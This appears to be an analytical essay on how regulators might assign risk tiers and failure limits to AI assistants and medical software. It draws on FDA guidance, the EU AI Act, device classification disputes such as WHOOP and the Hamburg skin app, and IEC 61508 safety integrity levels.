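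A general assistant seldom knows whether it is talking to a specialist or a patient, so the sensible default is to assume a patient. Specialists will then get some unnecessary caution, but assuming a specialist may give a patient an answer that only a specialist could use safely.

### Three other schemes

The FDA used a similar pair of questions in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. The draft assesses a model's risk by combining "model influence" (how much the AI's output counts compared with other evidence) and "decision consequence" (how much harm a wrong decision could do). In one of its examples, a model alone decides which trial participants need hospital monitoring after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model's risk is high.

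In another example, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, and the manufacturer also tests sample vials independently before release. The wrong volume could still harm a patient, but the second check reduces the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium. JD Supra's *FDA Issues New Recommendations on Use of AI for Medical Devices* lists this risk assessment as the third of seven steps, after the company defines the question and the context of use and before it plans how to show that the model is credible.

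Model influence is useful to a drug company because the company knows what other evidence it has. The developer of a chat assistant can't tell whether a user will also phone a nurse. If developers could claim a lower tier by assuming that users check answers elsewhere, they would have a strong incentive to make that assumption.

CORE-MD, a European research consortium, proposed a points-based score for AI medical software in 2025. The score covers three domains: valid clinical association (whether the software's output has a well-founded link to the patient's condition), technical performance, and clinical performance. EU guidance uses the same three headings for the clinical evaluation of software. Software with a high score would need extensive clinical investigation before approval, while makers of low-scoring software could do less beforehand and collect more evidence afterwards.

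Such a score gives finer distinctions than three or four classes and ties the result directly to the timing of the evidence. However, points can seem more precise than they are, and a total can hide which factor produced it. A developer who disputes a tier will want to know whether the problem is the severity of the harm or something a redesign could fix. CORE-MD also scores a whole device, so it is little help for an assistant whose next message could be about anything.

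The EU's AI Act assigns its high-risk tier by legal criteria rather than a score. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside body's assessment under those laws. Most medical AI meets this test because Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation leaves little software in Class I, where devices generally don't need outside assessment.

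Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and emergency patient triage. Some systems that pose no significant risk are exempt. Under the amended dates, the requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

A list is easier to apply than a pair of axes, and a company can often find its answer in an afternoon. But the list has gaps that seem odd given the stakes. It covers AI that helps a court research and interpret the law and software that assesses creditworthiness, but not an assistant that tells a tenant the deadline to appeal an eviction or an agent that can empty someone's bank account.

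### What to classify

A regulator could attach a tier to a model, a product, a function, a conversation or a single query. Tiering by model is the least useful option, because the same model may power both a rhyming game and a dose calculator. The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), rather than the underlying model on its own. Model developers could give the FDA confidential information about a model for device makers to refer to, but Hall Render stresses that this would not clear the model for any medical use.

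A product tier works well for an app that only calculates insulin doses, but it has the same weakness as a domain tier when one assistant calculates doses and also writes limericks.

Classifying by function avoids that problem. The FDA's two axes and the IMDRF's 2025 document both apply to functions. A company with a hospital product can list the product's functions and place each one on the axes. The developer of a general assistant could list only the common functions, such as answering questions about medicines.

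Assigning a tier to each query can cover requests that such a list leaves out, but a query can be misleading when read without the rest of its conversation, as with the man who asked what people usually do. If the tier applied to the whole conversation instead, one question about chest pain would put everything after it in the high tier, including a request for a soup recipe an hour later.

The best arrangement is probably to classify both before release and during use. Before release, a developer could classify the functions it knows about, which gives a regulator something to inspect and a tester something to sample. During use, the assistant would classify each message in context, which would cover requests that match no listed function. A message that matches a listed function would get at least that function's tier.

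### What the UpDoc clearance shows about functions

The FDA has cleared UpDoc, an insulin product that patients can talk to, though it is less clear whether UpDoc counts as generative AI. The clearance letter and summary (FDA, 2025; K253281, dated 23 December 2025) describe a prescription-only Class II drug dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes.

A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by keypad, voice or chat, and the app computes the next dose from the clinician's plan. By default, it can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

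The company did no clinical testing. It submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and compared UpDoc with an earlier dose calculator. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* allows certain later changes without a new submission if the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. Neither document mentions a language model.

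In June 2026 the company announced clearance of what it described as the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects that announcement to the December clearance. Despite its title, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) presented it as less certain that the announcement and the clearance concerned the same product. By August Innolitics was citing K253281 as proof that a narrow language-model function can be cleared through the 510(k) process. Yet in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI-enabled device, though it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component.

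Both accounts could be correct. The FDA may not count a device as generative if a language model only handles the conversation while fixed rules set the dose. That explanation would fit the documents, but the agency has not publicly explained the discrepancy. According to the record, the FDA cleared a rule-based dose calculator with a conversational interface, and the company says the interface uses language models.

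Innolitics point out that in a design like this, the main danger is that the language model might pass on the wrong facts, rather than invent a dose. If a patient reports a reading of 80 and the software records 180, the calculator applies the clinician's rules correctly to a false number, and may raise a dose that it should have left alone or cut. Recording the reading therefore has the same stakes as the calculation that uses it, even though it looks like clerical work. A developer who splits a product into functions has to trace where each function's output goes before assigning any of them a low tier.

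Similar answers can also receive different amounts of review depending on the product that gives them. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no premarket submission. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight. A patient who asks one of them about basal insulin may get a dose that isn't based on a clinician's plan or subject to a 20% limit.

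### Six requests on the two axes

Turning the axes into tiers requires choosing boundaries. One simple rule, invented here for illustration, first places a request in the low, middle or high tier depending on whether a wrong output would have limited, moderate or severe consequences. The request then moves down a tier if the output only informs, and up a tier if the system acts autonomously, but never below low or above high. It stays in the same tier if the output directs action or the system acts under supervision.

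The table applies this rule to six requests. The FDA's examples cover only the first three, and the agency has not assigned a tier to any of them.

| Request | Activity | Consequences | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cream to use on a poison ivy rash | Directs action | Limited | Low |
| Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain | Directs action | Severe | High |
| How to adjust a basal insulin dose | Directs action | Severe | High |
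| The last day to appeal a small-claims judgment | Directs action | Moderate | Middle |
| An agent told to pay a $900 invoice without asking again | Acts autonomously | Moderate | High |
| A poem about autumn | Informs only | Limited | Low |

A poison ivy rash usually clears up by itself, so a poor choice of cream leaves the user itching for some days. But the rash can spread to the eyes, and someone who has breathed smoke from burning poison ivy can become dangerously ill. Careful people could disagree about which tier rash questions belong in. One might put them all in the middle tier until the user has ruled out these dangers. Another might object that almost any minor complaint has a rare dangerous version, so the middle tier would soon fill up with questions about hay fever and sore throats.

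Chest pain belongs in the high tier because it may be a heart attack, and an hour's delay can be fatal. If the user is 20 and has a sore chest the day after lifting weights, the likeliest cause is a strained muscle. That would lower the tier if it were based on risk, but not if it were based on stakes, because wrong reassurance would be just as harmful if the cause turned out to be a heart attack. A high tier doesn't mean that the assistant should send everyone to hospital. Hall Render notes that the FDA is considering errors in both directions, since needless visits lead to unnecessary care, anxiety and, over time, less trust in the advice.

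With insulin, the dispute is over whether safeguards should lower the tier. In UpDoc's case, a clinician has set the plan and the software limits each change, so one person might argue for the middle tier. Another would follow the IMDRF's 2025 document and categorise the function before considering safeguards, then count the limit as evidence that the product meets the high tier's requirements. The second approach is safer for a standard because, under the first, a software update could remove the limit while the product kept its lower tier. If the system controls a pump without asking anyone, the activity level also rises, but the tier is already the highest.

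The legal deadline directs action rather than just informing when the user has supplied the date of the judgment and asked for the last day to file, because the user will probably plan around the answer. Giving a date that is too late is much worse than giving one that is too early, since it may end the case rather than just rush the filing. A small claim belongs in the middle tier because the loss is mostly money. An appeal against eviction or deportation would belong in the high tier.

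People trained in device regulation may object to that last step because their scales measure injury and death, not the loss of a home. Others would point out that the user can ring the court to confirm the date, while a patient can't confirm a dose at midnight. That is a fair argument for a lawyer, who knows to check, but a tenant who has never been to court may not realise that the date needs confirming.

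An agent that pays a $900 invoice from a fraudster may lose the user's money for good. Because the agent acts without asking the user again, the rule raises the request from the middle tier to the high tier. If the user has to confirm the recipient and the amount, the payment counts as supervised and stays in the middle tier. It is debatable whether a confirmation screen amounts to supervision. Users probably read the screen if they approve one payment a week, but they may not if they approve fifty a day. The amount is no better as a guide, because losing $900 may leave some users unable to pay next month's rent while only inconveniencing others.

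The poem is the easiest of the six to assign, and most poems will stay in the low tier whatever method a regulator chooses. But a request for a farewell poem to one's family could come from someone who is moving abroad or from someone who is thinking about suicide. The stakes are trivial if we consider only the poem, but as high as for chest pain if we consider what happens when the assistant fails to notice a person in danger. A careful reader might want to see the rest of the conversation before choosing a tier.

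## Settling disputes over classification

A developer who thinks a tier is too high will want to know who can change it. In device law, the maker usually chooses the class first, and others become involved only if the product needs outside review or somebody objects. Several recent disputes depended on one or two words in a rule, so they are useful to anyone drafting tiers for AI.

### Who decides

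In the United States, a maker looks through the FDA's list of device types for the entry that matches its product. If the match is unclear, the maker can ask the agency in writing, under section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which class and requirements apply. The law gives the FDA 60 days to reply. The reply does not clear the product for sale, and the agency may reach a different view once it sees a full submission. A maker that decides its product isn't a device may never ask, and may hear from the agency only after launch.

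In the EU, if a maker and its notified body disagree about the class, the national authority in the maker's home country decides. A member state can also ask the European Commission to rule on a device's class, or on whether a product is a device. More often, national authorities discuss a doubtful product and publish their agreed answer in a non-binding manual of borderline cases. Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can order the maker to correct the class or withdraw the product.

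These checks are weakest for the lowest class. A maker who wrongly chooses Class IIa over IIb has to defend that choice to a notified body, but one who wrongly chooses Class I usually does not. Enforcement also varies by location. According to OpenRegulatory, Hamburg had a reputation as a place where companies could still sell Class I software, which probably would not have been possible in Berlin. If AI developers could put their own systems in the lowest tier, they would be most tempted to make the mistake that nobody checks before release.

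### WHOOP and the meaning of a blood pressure reading

WHOOP makes a wearable fitness tracker. In May 2025 it launched Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. In July the FDA told the company that it was selling an unauthorised medical device. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) records the arguments on both sides.

WHOOP argued that it did not intend the feature to diagnose or treat any disease. It also relied on a provision that excludes software from device law if the software is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Fitt Insider's *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables* (2025) reported that WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the letter "regulatory overreach". He noted that wellness products may already show heart rate and breathing, and that WHOOP tells users the feature doesn't diagnose conditions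 and needs calibrating with an ordinary cuff.

The FDA looked at what the feature does, which is to estimate systolic and diastolic blood pressure and show them on a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones. In the agency's view, such an estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", whatever the maker calls it. The FDA had already cleared other blood pressure products as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosis. It gave WHOOP's disclaimers little weight and pointed to people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

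The agency also argued that even if the feature were a wellness product, it would fall outside the FDA's lenient policy for low-risk ones. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with high blood pressure, which usually causes no symptoms. If a doctor then measured a high value, the doctor and patient might both blame it on nerves about the appointment. Treatment could come late or never, and the patient might have a stroke.

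Both arguments were about the feature's purpose and stakes, not its accuracy, so better test results would not have settled the dispute. WHOOP said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings, and SGB Media reports that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy.

Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach aggressive. The agency later softened it, updating its wellness guidance on 6 January 2026. SGB Media reports that the new version allows products to measure blood pressure without being regulated as devices if the purpose is solely wellness. On 17 June the FDA closed the WHOOP case. Krueger (2026), in *Closeout Letter*, wrote that WHOOP had changed the product and its labelling, and that the agency did not intend to enforce device requirements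 against the modified version.

That outcome leaves the original question open. Under the wellness policy, the FDA chooses not to examine whether a low-risk product is a device, so it never conceded that WHOOP was right. Krueger also doesn't name the changes. A falsely low reading is as dangerous as it was in 2025, unless the changes made people less likely to rely on one. So a rival with a similar feature can't tell whether WHOOP's changes or the FDA's new policy led to the outcome. An AI regulator that wanted its decisions to guide other developers would have to publish its reasons.

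### Software that advises a doctor

US law draws another boundary around clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. In 2016 Congress excluded such software from device law if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

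A program that suggests three antibiotics for an infection and shows the doctor the test results and guideline behind each may well fall outside device law. A program that gives the doctor an unexplained score would probably fall under it, because the doctor has no way to check the score. Software that looks for strokes on CT scans falls under device law however well its results are explained, because it analyses images.

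The boundary is harder to apply when software gives only one recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. In January 2026, the agency revised this, saying it would not enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That is sensible, since a doctor gains nothing from seeing bad alternatives. But specialists often disagree about whether a second option is reasonable, so a developer can probably find a specialist who says it isn't.

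Language models also make it harder to judge whether software meets the condition about independent review. A model can produce fluent reasons for any recommendation, and those reasons may have little to do with how it reached the answer. A better test would give doctors a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and count how many errors they caught using the explanations provided. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so this test would not apply when a patient asks a chat assistant about insulin.

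### The Hamburg skin app

Two companies, OnlineDoctor and Dermanostic, let patients photograph a skin problem, fill in a questionnaire and receive a dermatologist's assessment. DocCheck, a medical news site, reported that both were bidding for a contract with Techniker Krankenkasse, a German health insurer. OnlineDoctor had put its software on the market as a Class I device under the old EU rules, so it could keep selling it during a transition period while it sought Class IIa certification. Dermanostic, which could not use the transition period, had declared its app Class I under the new rules, and OnlineDoctor went to court to stop it.

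A competitor can do this in Germany because selling a device in too low a class may count as unfair competition. The maker saves the time and money that its rivals spend on a notified body, as Taylor Wessing (2024) explains. OpenRegulatory puts the auditors' fees alone at €40,000 to €80,000.

The case depended on the word "provide" in Rule 11, which puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa or above. Dermanostic argued that its app only passed information from the patient to the doctor, without analysing it. The Regional Court of Hamburg accepted the app's Class I classification in January 2024. In June the Higher Regional Court disagreed and barred the company from offering the app for its stated purpose without certification in Class IIa or higher.

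*OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, an account of the ruling by the law firm CMS, gives the appeal court's reasons. The court found that separating "simple" from "qualified" information would create uncertainty. It did not matter that the app made no diagnosis itself, because the photographs and answers were usually the doctor's only basis for one. The questionnaire also changed according to the patient's answers, so the app influenced what the doctor learned. Finally, a narrow reading of the regulation would conflict with its aim of a high level of health protection.

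Critics replied that the patient provides the information and the app only forwards it. OpenRegulatory objected that under the court's reading, WhatsApp and a fax machine in a doctor's office would also be medical devices. The adaptive questionnaire partly answers this objection, because it selects which questions the patient sees and a fax machine doesn't. If the questionnaire leaves out whether a mole has changed, the dermatologist may not find out. But the court did not rely on the questionnaire when it interpreted "provide", so the objection still has some force against the wider reasoning.

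A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* sets out the further argument that the court should have assessed the concrete risk. A dermatologist who receives a blurred photograph can ask for another, and certifying the software can't stop a doctor from misreading a good one. DocCheck quotes a circular from a dermatologists' association that once had a cooperation agreement with OnlineDoctor. The circular describes a consumer test in which a doctor working through Dermanostic missed a melanoma. Even if the account is fair, it shows a doctor's error and gives little evidence of whether the app contributed to it.

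EU guidance lists telemedicine systems among communication systems, which are not medical devices, and OpenRegulatory complains that neither the court nor Dermanostic mentioned this in the case. CMS explains that both companies had accepted that the app was a device, so in urgent civil proceedings the court did not have to decide the point. Dermanostic had presumably wanted device status to help with insurers' tenders and reimbursement. The court may therefore have classified a product that didn't need a class, which is a risk whenever competitors rather than a regulator decide what to argue about.

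DocCheck reported that Dermanostic continued to offer the app in Class I for "improving patient management", and Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue* reported that a changed version had avoided the ban. Even so, by July 2026 the app's instructions for use, Dermanostic's *Gebrauchsanweisung* (2026), declared it a Class IIa device whose purpose includes the structured collection of medical information. According to the instructions, an AI feature that identifies the user's skin type is a separate function with no medical purpose.

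In *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen für die Digitalisierung* (2024), the German digital health association Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung called the decision a hurdle for digital medicine. CMS's *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany* warns that such a broad reading could undermine Class I altogether.

### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

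The European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 on 16 December 2025. An official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the aim was to align software classes better with clinical risk. The new text makes Class I the default, then lists exceptions based on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the software "informs" or "drives" clinical management.

Lawyers disagree about how the EU's proposed overhaul of its medical device rules would classify software. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* reads the proposal as leaving software in Class I unless it informs or drives clinical management in a serious or critical situation. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all medical software to stay in Class IIa or above. The second reading fits the wording better, because one exception puts software for non-serious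 situations in Class IIa. Since the strictest relevant provision applies, it is hard to see what software would be left in Class I.

COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) makes the same criticism, but its main complaint is about the terms "inform" and "drive". In the IMDRF's 2014 definitions, software that informs may offer options or aggregate information, and it is unclear whether it has to do both. Much software gives one conclusion and no options, and on a strict reading all such software drives management.

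COCIR says regulators could tolerate this vagueness as long as both words usually led to review by a notified body. If Class I became a realistic outcome for software that informs, a maker could avoid outside review by successfully disputing which verb applies, or by choosing the verb carefully when writing the intended purpose. COCIR also finds "risk of causing" unclear, because the risk could come from the output, the disease or what somebody does next. A very unlikely chain of events might then be enough to raise the class.

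Its alternative replaces the two verbs with a single question about whether a health professional oversees the output. The table compares the two texts. When more than one class applies in the Commission's columns, the highest is used.

| Patient's situation | Commission: informs | Commission: drives | Commission: risk of the harm named in the text | COCIR: professional oversight | COCIR: no professional oversight |
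|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III (death or irreversible deterioration) | IIa | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb (serious deterioration or surgery) | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa | I | I |

COCIR's version would place some software in Class I, such as software for seasonal allergies. It would also put the disputed skin app in Class IIa if a possible melanoma counts as a critical situation, because a dermatologist reads every case. The Hamburg court also put the app in Class IIa, but COCIR's version would do so without an argument over the word "provide".

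The proposal was still at an early stage in March 2026, when *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, listed it as legislation in progress. COCIR was lobbying for changes in late April. The existing Rule 11 remains in force until Parliament and the Council adopt a replacement.

### What can go wrong with oversight

COCIR argues that an inspector can check oversight by asking whether a professional sees the output before anyone acts on it and whether that person can reject it. These are better questions than whether software informs or drives. However, COCIR also counts it as oversight when a doctor is "on the loop", meaning that the doctor monitors performance over time instead of confirming each output, for example on a dashboard that shows whether accuracy is drifting.

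COCIR's allowance for human oversight goes too far. Without oversight, COCIR would put an app that tells users whether a photographed mole looks like melanoma in Class III. If a dermatologist watched monthly accuracy figures, the app could arguably drop two steps to Class IIa, even though the user would get the same answer at the same moment, with nobody to correct it. COCIR does say that oversight must be real, timely and "not merely nominal or retrospective", but monthly figures mostly show errors after they have happened. Limiting the lower class to apps whose every output is reviewed by a professional before anyone acts on it would remove much of this problem.

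Even that version relies on people doing what the maker expects. A doctor who must approve 200 doses in a shift may approve them all without reviewing them. A maker can write "for use under professional supervision" into an intended purpose about as easily as "informs clinical management". Unlike the second claim, the first can be checked by an inspector who visits a hospital to see whether anyone reviews the outputs, but only after the product has been classified.

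COCIR would prefer to abolish Class III for independent software. It points out that the EU's device database contains only three Class III software products, all of which program implanted nerve stimulators, and says it knows of no established market for independent software as risky as the most dangerous implants. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the cost of Class III may have led companies to avoid such products or to describe them in ways that put them in a lower class. COCIR also represents companies that would benefit from lower classes. Its criticism of the Commission's wording may still be right, but its preferred replacement needs more scrutiny.

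### The exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act also lets some developers argue that their systems don't belong in its high-risk tier. Under Article 6(3), a system intended for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. It doesn't cover systems that profile people.

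The developer makes this judgment and must document it before release. A market surveillance authority can later overrule it and fine a developer who misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. The exemption doesn't apply to medical devices that need a notified body, so the maker of an insulin app couldn't claim it.

Software that transcribes emergency calls probably qualifies, while software that ranks them by urgency probably doesn't. Software that summarises each call and puts the most alarming symptom first is harder to classify. The developer can call the summary preparatory, but a dispatcher with ten callers waiting may decide almost entirely from that first line. "Materially influencing" has much the same weakness as "driving", because whether it applies depends on how busy people use the output.

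The Act's introductory text lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Hamburg court, however, gave the structured collection of data as one of its reasons for requiring a higher class. A developer therefore can't assume that an argument that works under one EU law will work under another.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, and the Commission released a draft in May. The draft exempts general-purpose systems that reliably refuse election-related requests. Such an exemption would be circular for robustness tiers, because someone would have to test the refusals to determine the system's tier, while the tier is supposed to determine how strict the test should be. Assigning the tier before considering safeguards, as with the limit on insulin doses, would avoid this problem.

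### Comments on the FDA's axes

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and AI developers, supported the idea of two axes but said the FDA had not given companies or its own reviewers a consistent way to place a product on them.

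The Chamber's main example is the line between outputs that direct action and those that don't. It accepts the FDA's point that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. But a developer learns from this only that the added phrase won't lower the level. The Chamber wants objective criteria for what counts as directive, with worked examples from different areas of medicine, and it wants industry, clinicians and standards bodies to help write them. The criteria should cover advice that sends people to hospital needlessly as well as advice that wrongly keeps them at home.

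It also asks the FDA not to assume that a product is riskier just because patients use it. A tool that collects points for a patient to raise at a future appointment differs from one that recommends changing a medicine now. That distinction is sound, and it is easier to judge how soon the user will act than how directive the wording sounds.

Two of the Chamber's other requests conflict. It wants objective placement criteria, which usually produce a line somewhere, but it also wants requirements to rise smoothly, because sharp lines encourage companies to design around them. A regulator could reduce the conflict by using clear criteria to place a product in a tier and then varying the amount of evidence required within each tier. The Chamber would go further and keep the axes out of formal classification, so that they guide evidence and risk management while existing law determines the class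 and the route to market.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. If a product gets a lower class because a doctor checks its output, the developer saves money while the doctor takes on unpaid work and perhaps the blame for missed errors. A standard that gives credit for human review should therefore require the developer to show that reviewers have the time and information to catch errors.

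### What makes a criterion decidable

A criterion is decidable if people with the same facts but different interests would usually reach the same answer. The facts about WHOOP's feature were fairly easy to establish, since anybody could see that it displayed two blood pressure figures, but the parties could argue for much longer about whether its purpose was wellness. Similarly, the parties in Hamburg agreed on what the app did with photographs and answers, and disputed only whether the word "provide" covered it.

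Criteria based on visible features are easier to apply, but they can cover too much. For example, "any software that carries information a doctor uses" is a clear criterion that also includes the fax machine. The drafter has to choose features that track the possible harm reasonably well, then list exceptions for the obvious misfits. Published decisions help with the remaining cases if they give reasons, but the WHOOP case ended without any.

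A regulator can test a draft criterion before adopting it. In a hypothetical trial, two reviewers each sort the same 200 answers from a chat assistant into those that inform and those that direct action. Each labels 160 as informing and 40 as directing, and they agree on 170 answers, or 85%. Two people who applied those labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. In this trial, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

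The two reviewers also agreed less often on the stricter label, "directing", than on "informing". Both labelled 145 answers as informing and 25 as directing, and they split on the other 30. They therefore agreed on fewer than half of the 55 answers that at least one of them considered directing. A developer who received the stricter label would have a good chance of finding a reviewer to contradict it.

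For medicines, the regulator might then replace "directs action" with a narrower test of whether the answer, read with the earlier messages, states a dose or a change of dose that the user could follow without asking anyone else. This would cover the assistant that told a man on 20 units of insulin that people with readings like his often go up to 22, but also some harmless textbook answers about usual starting doses. That is probably acceptable for a high-stakes tier, because wrongly including an answer creates extra work for the developer, while wrongly excluding one may lead a patient to take the wrong dose.

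Some answers will still divide reviewers. The standard could put those in the higher tier until an independent panel decides, set a deadline for the panel, and require it to publish the answer with its reasons. The delay would burden the developer, who would at least know whom to persuade and what evidence might change the result.

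## Setting a failure limit for each tier

A developer who knows that the insulin question is in a high tier still needs to know how reliable the answers must be. Each tier therefore needs a failure limit, the highest share of its queries on which the assistant may fail. A regulator should find this limit easier to defend if it is calculated from the number of people the assistant may harm in a year, because nobody could explain why a round number should be one failure in 1,000 and not one in 10,000. No regulator has done this calculation for chat assistants, so the inputs used here are assumptions.

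### What counts as a failure

Suppose the man taking 20 units of basal insulin asks what to take tonight, and clinicians who saw his readings would accept anything from 20 to 24 units. An answer of 22 normally passes, and 60 fails. But 22 also fails if he has mentioned waking up shaky and sweating, because those can be signs of low blood sugar overnight, and a careful clinician wouldn't raise his dose. A spelling mistake doesn't make an answer fail. A workable rule is that a response fails if a user who relied on it could end up materially worse off than with an answer a competent professional would accept.

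A fixed dose range would be easier to check. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), guidance from Spain's AI supervision agency, says that an AI-controlled insulin pump must stay within the manufacturer's recommended doses. That rule catches the most extreme errors, but 40 units may be an ordinary dose for some patients and far too much for others.

The definition of failure also affects the risk calculation. If spelling mistakes count as failures, the assistant fails more often, but the average failure is less likely to hurt anyone. A developer could understate the risk by using a broad definition to estimate how often failures cause harm and a narrow one to count failures. The standard therefore has to require the same definition for the estimate and the count.

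### From tolerable harms to a limit

The formula divides the harm a regulator will tolerate by the harm that would occur if the assistant failed every time:

failure limit = tolerable harms per year ÷ (queries per year × chance that a failure causes harm)

Suppose an assistant gets 1,000,000 queries a day, 1% of them are high-stakes, and one failure in 100 on those queries causes serious harm. That makes 3.65 million high-stakes queries a year, and if the assistant failed on all of them, it would cause 36,500 serious harms. A regulator that tolerates 10 such harms a year would set the limit at 10 ÷ 36,500, or about 0.027%. The assistant could then fail on 1,000 high-stakes queries a year, or one in 3,650.

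The other 361 million queries are ordinary, and a failure on one causes at most minor harm, such as a ruined dinner or a wasted afternoon. If the regulator tolerates 100,000 such harms a year and one failure in 100 again causes harm, the failure limit is about 2.8%, or one query in 36. Both results assume that the assistant recognises every high-stakes query.

The table shows how the high-stakes limit moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

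| Assumption changed | High-stakes limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.027% |
| 10 million queries a day instead of 1 million | 0.0027% |
| 5% of queries are high-stakes instead of 1% | 0.0055% |
| One failure in 10 causes harm instead of one in 100 | 0.0027% |
| One failure in 1,000 causes harm | 0.27% |
| 1 serious harm tolerated a year instead of 10 | 0.0027% |
| 100 serious harms tolerated a year | 0.27% |

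Changing two assumptions at once can move the limit much further. With 100 tolerable harms and a one-in-1,000 chance of harm, it rises to 2.7%, almost the same as for limericks. With one tolerable harm and a one-in-10 chance, it falls to 0.00027%. The formula can also give a limit above 100%, which means that harm no longer restricts the failure rate. If only one ordinary failure in 10,000 caused a minor harm, for example, the ordinary limit would be 277%, and any limit on bad limericks would have to come from what customers will tolerate.

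The limit also depends on traffic. An assistant with only 10,000 queries a day would get a high-stakes limit of 2.7%, so its users would face 100 times the risk per question just because it handles fewer questions. A regulator could give every assistant the same limit by fixing the tolerable harm per million high-stakes queries, which is about 2.7 in the running example. Total harm would still grow with traffic, so the regulator might also want a yearly cap for the largest assistants.

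### Failure rates in industrial safety

Engineers already use this kind of calculation under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. As Brown (2000) explains in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, an engineer estimates how often an accident would happen without the safety system, decides how often it would be tolerable, and divides the tolerable rate by the estimated one. If a tank would burst once in 10 years without a shutdown, and the plant can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, the shutdown may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

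The result falls into one of four safety integrity levels, each with a range of failure rates.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The percentages apply to systems that generally have to act less than once a year, and the hourly rates apply to systems that act more often or continuously. By percentage, the limit of 0.027% would fall in Level 3. But an assistant that answers 10,000 high-stakes queries a day acts continuously, and 10 serious harms a year is about 1,100 per million hours, more than 100 times the maximum for even Level 1. The hourly rates suit a system that guards one plant better than an assistant that serves thousands of people at once, so an AI standard could use the same method without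 adopting the levels.

IEC 61508 doesn't set a tolerable level of risk. Brown lists the considerations for setting one, including how severe the injury is, how many people are exposed and how often, and what those people think about the risk. How often each person is exposed matters a good deal for the assistant. If the 3.65 million high-stakes queries come from as many different people, each person has about a one-in-365,000 chance of serious harm in a year. If they come from 10,000 people with diabetes who ask every day, each person has a one-in-1,000 chance. A regulator might accept the first risk and refuse the second, although the number of harms is the same.

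Two other features of the standard would be useful for AI. Companies can't claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours unless its makers built it to the standard. This stops companies from using optimistic claims to weaken the requirement on the safety system. An AI standard could forbid developers from assuming, without evidence, that fewer than one failure in 100 causes harm. The level also determines which development methods the standard recommends, because some faults are in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Language models also have such faults, so a failure limit would need to come with requirements for how developers find and fix them.

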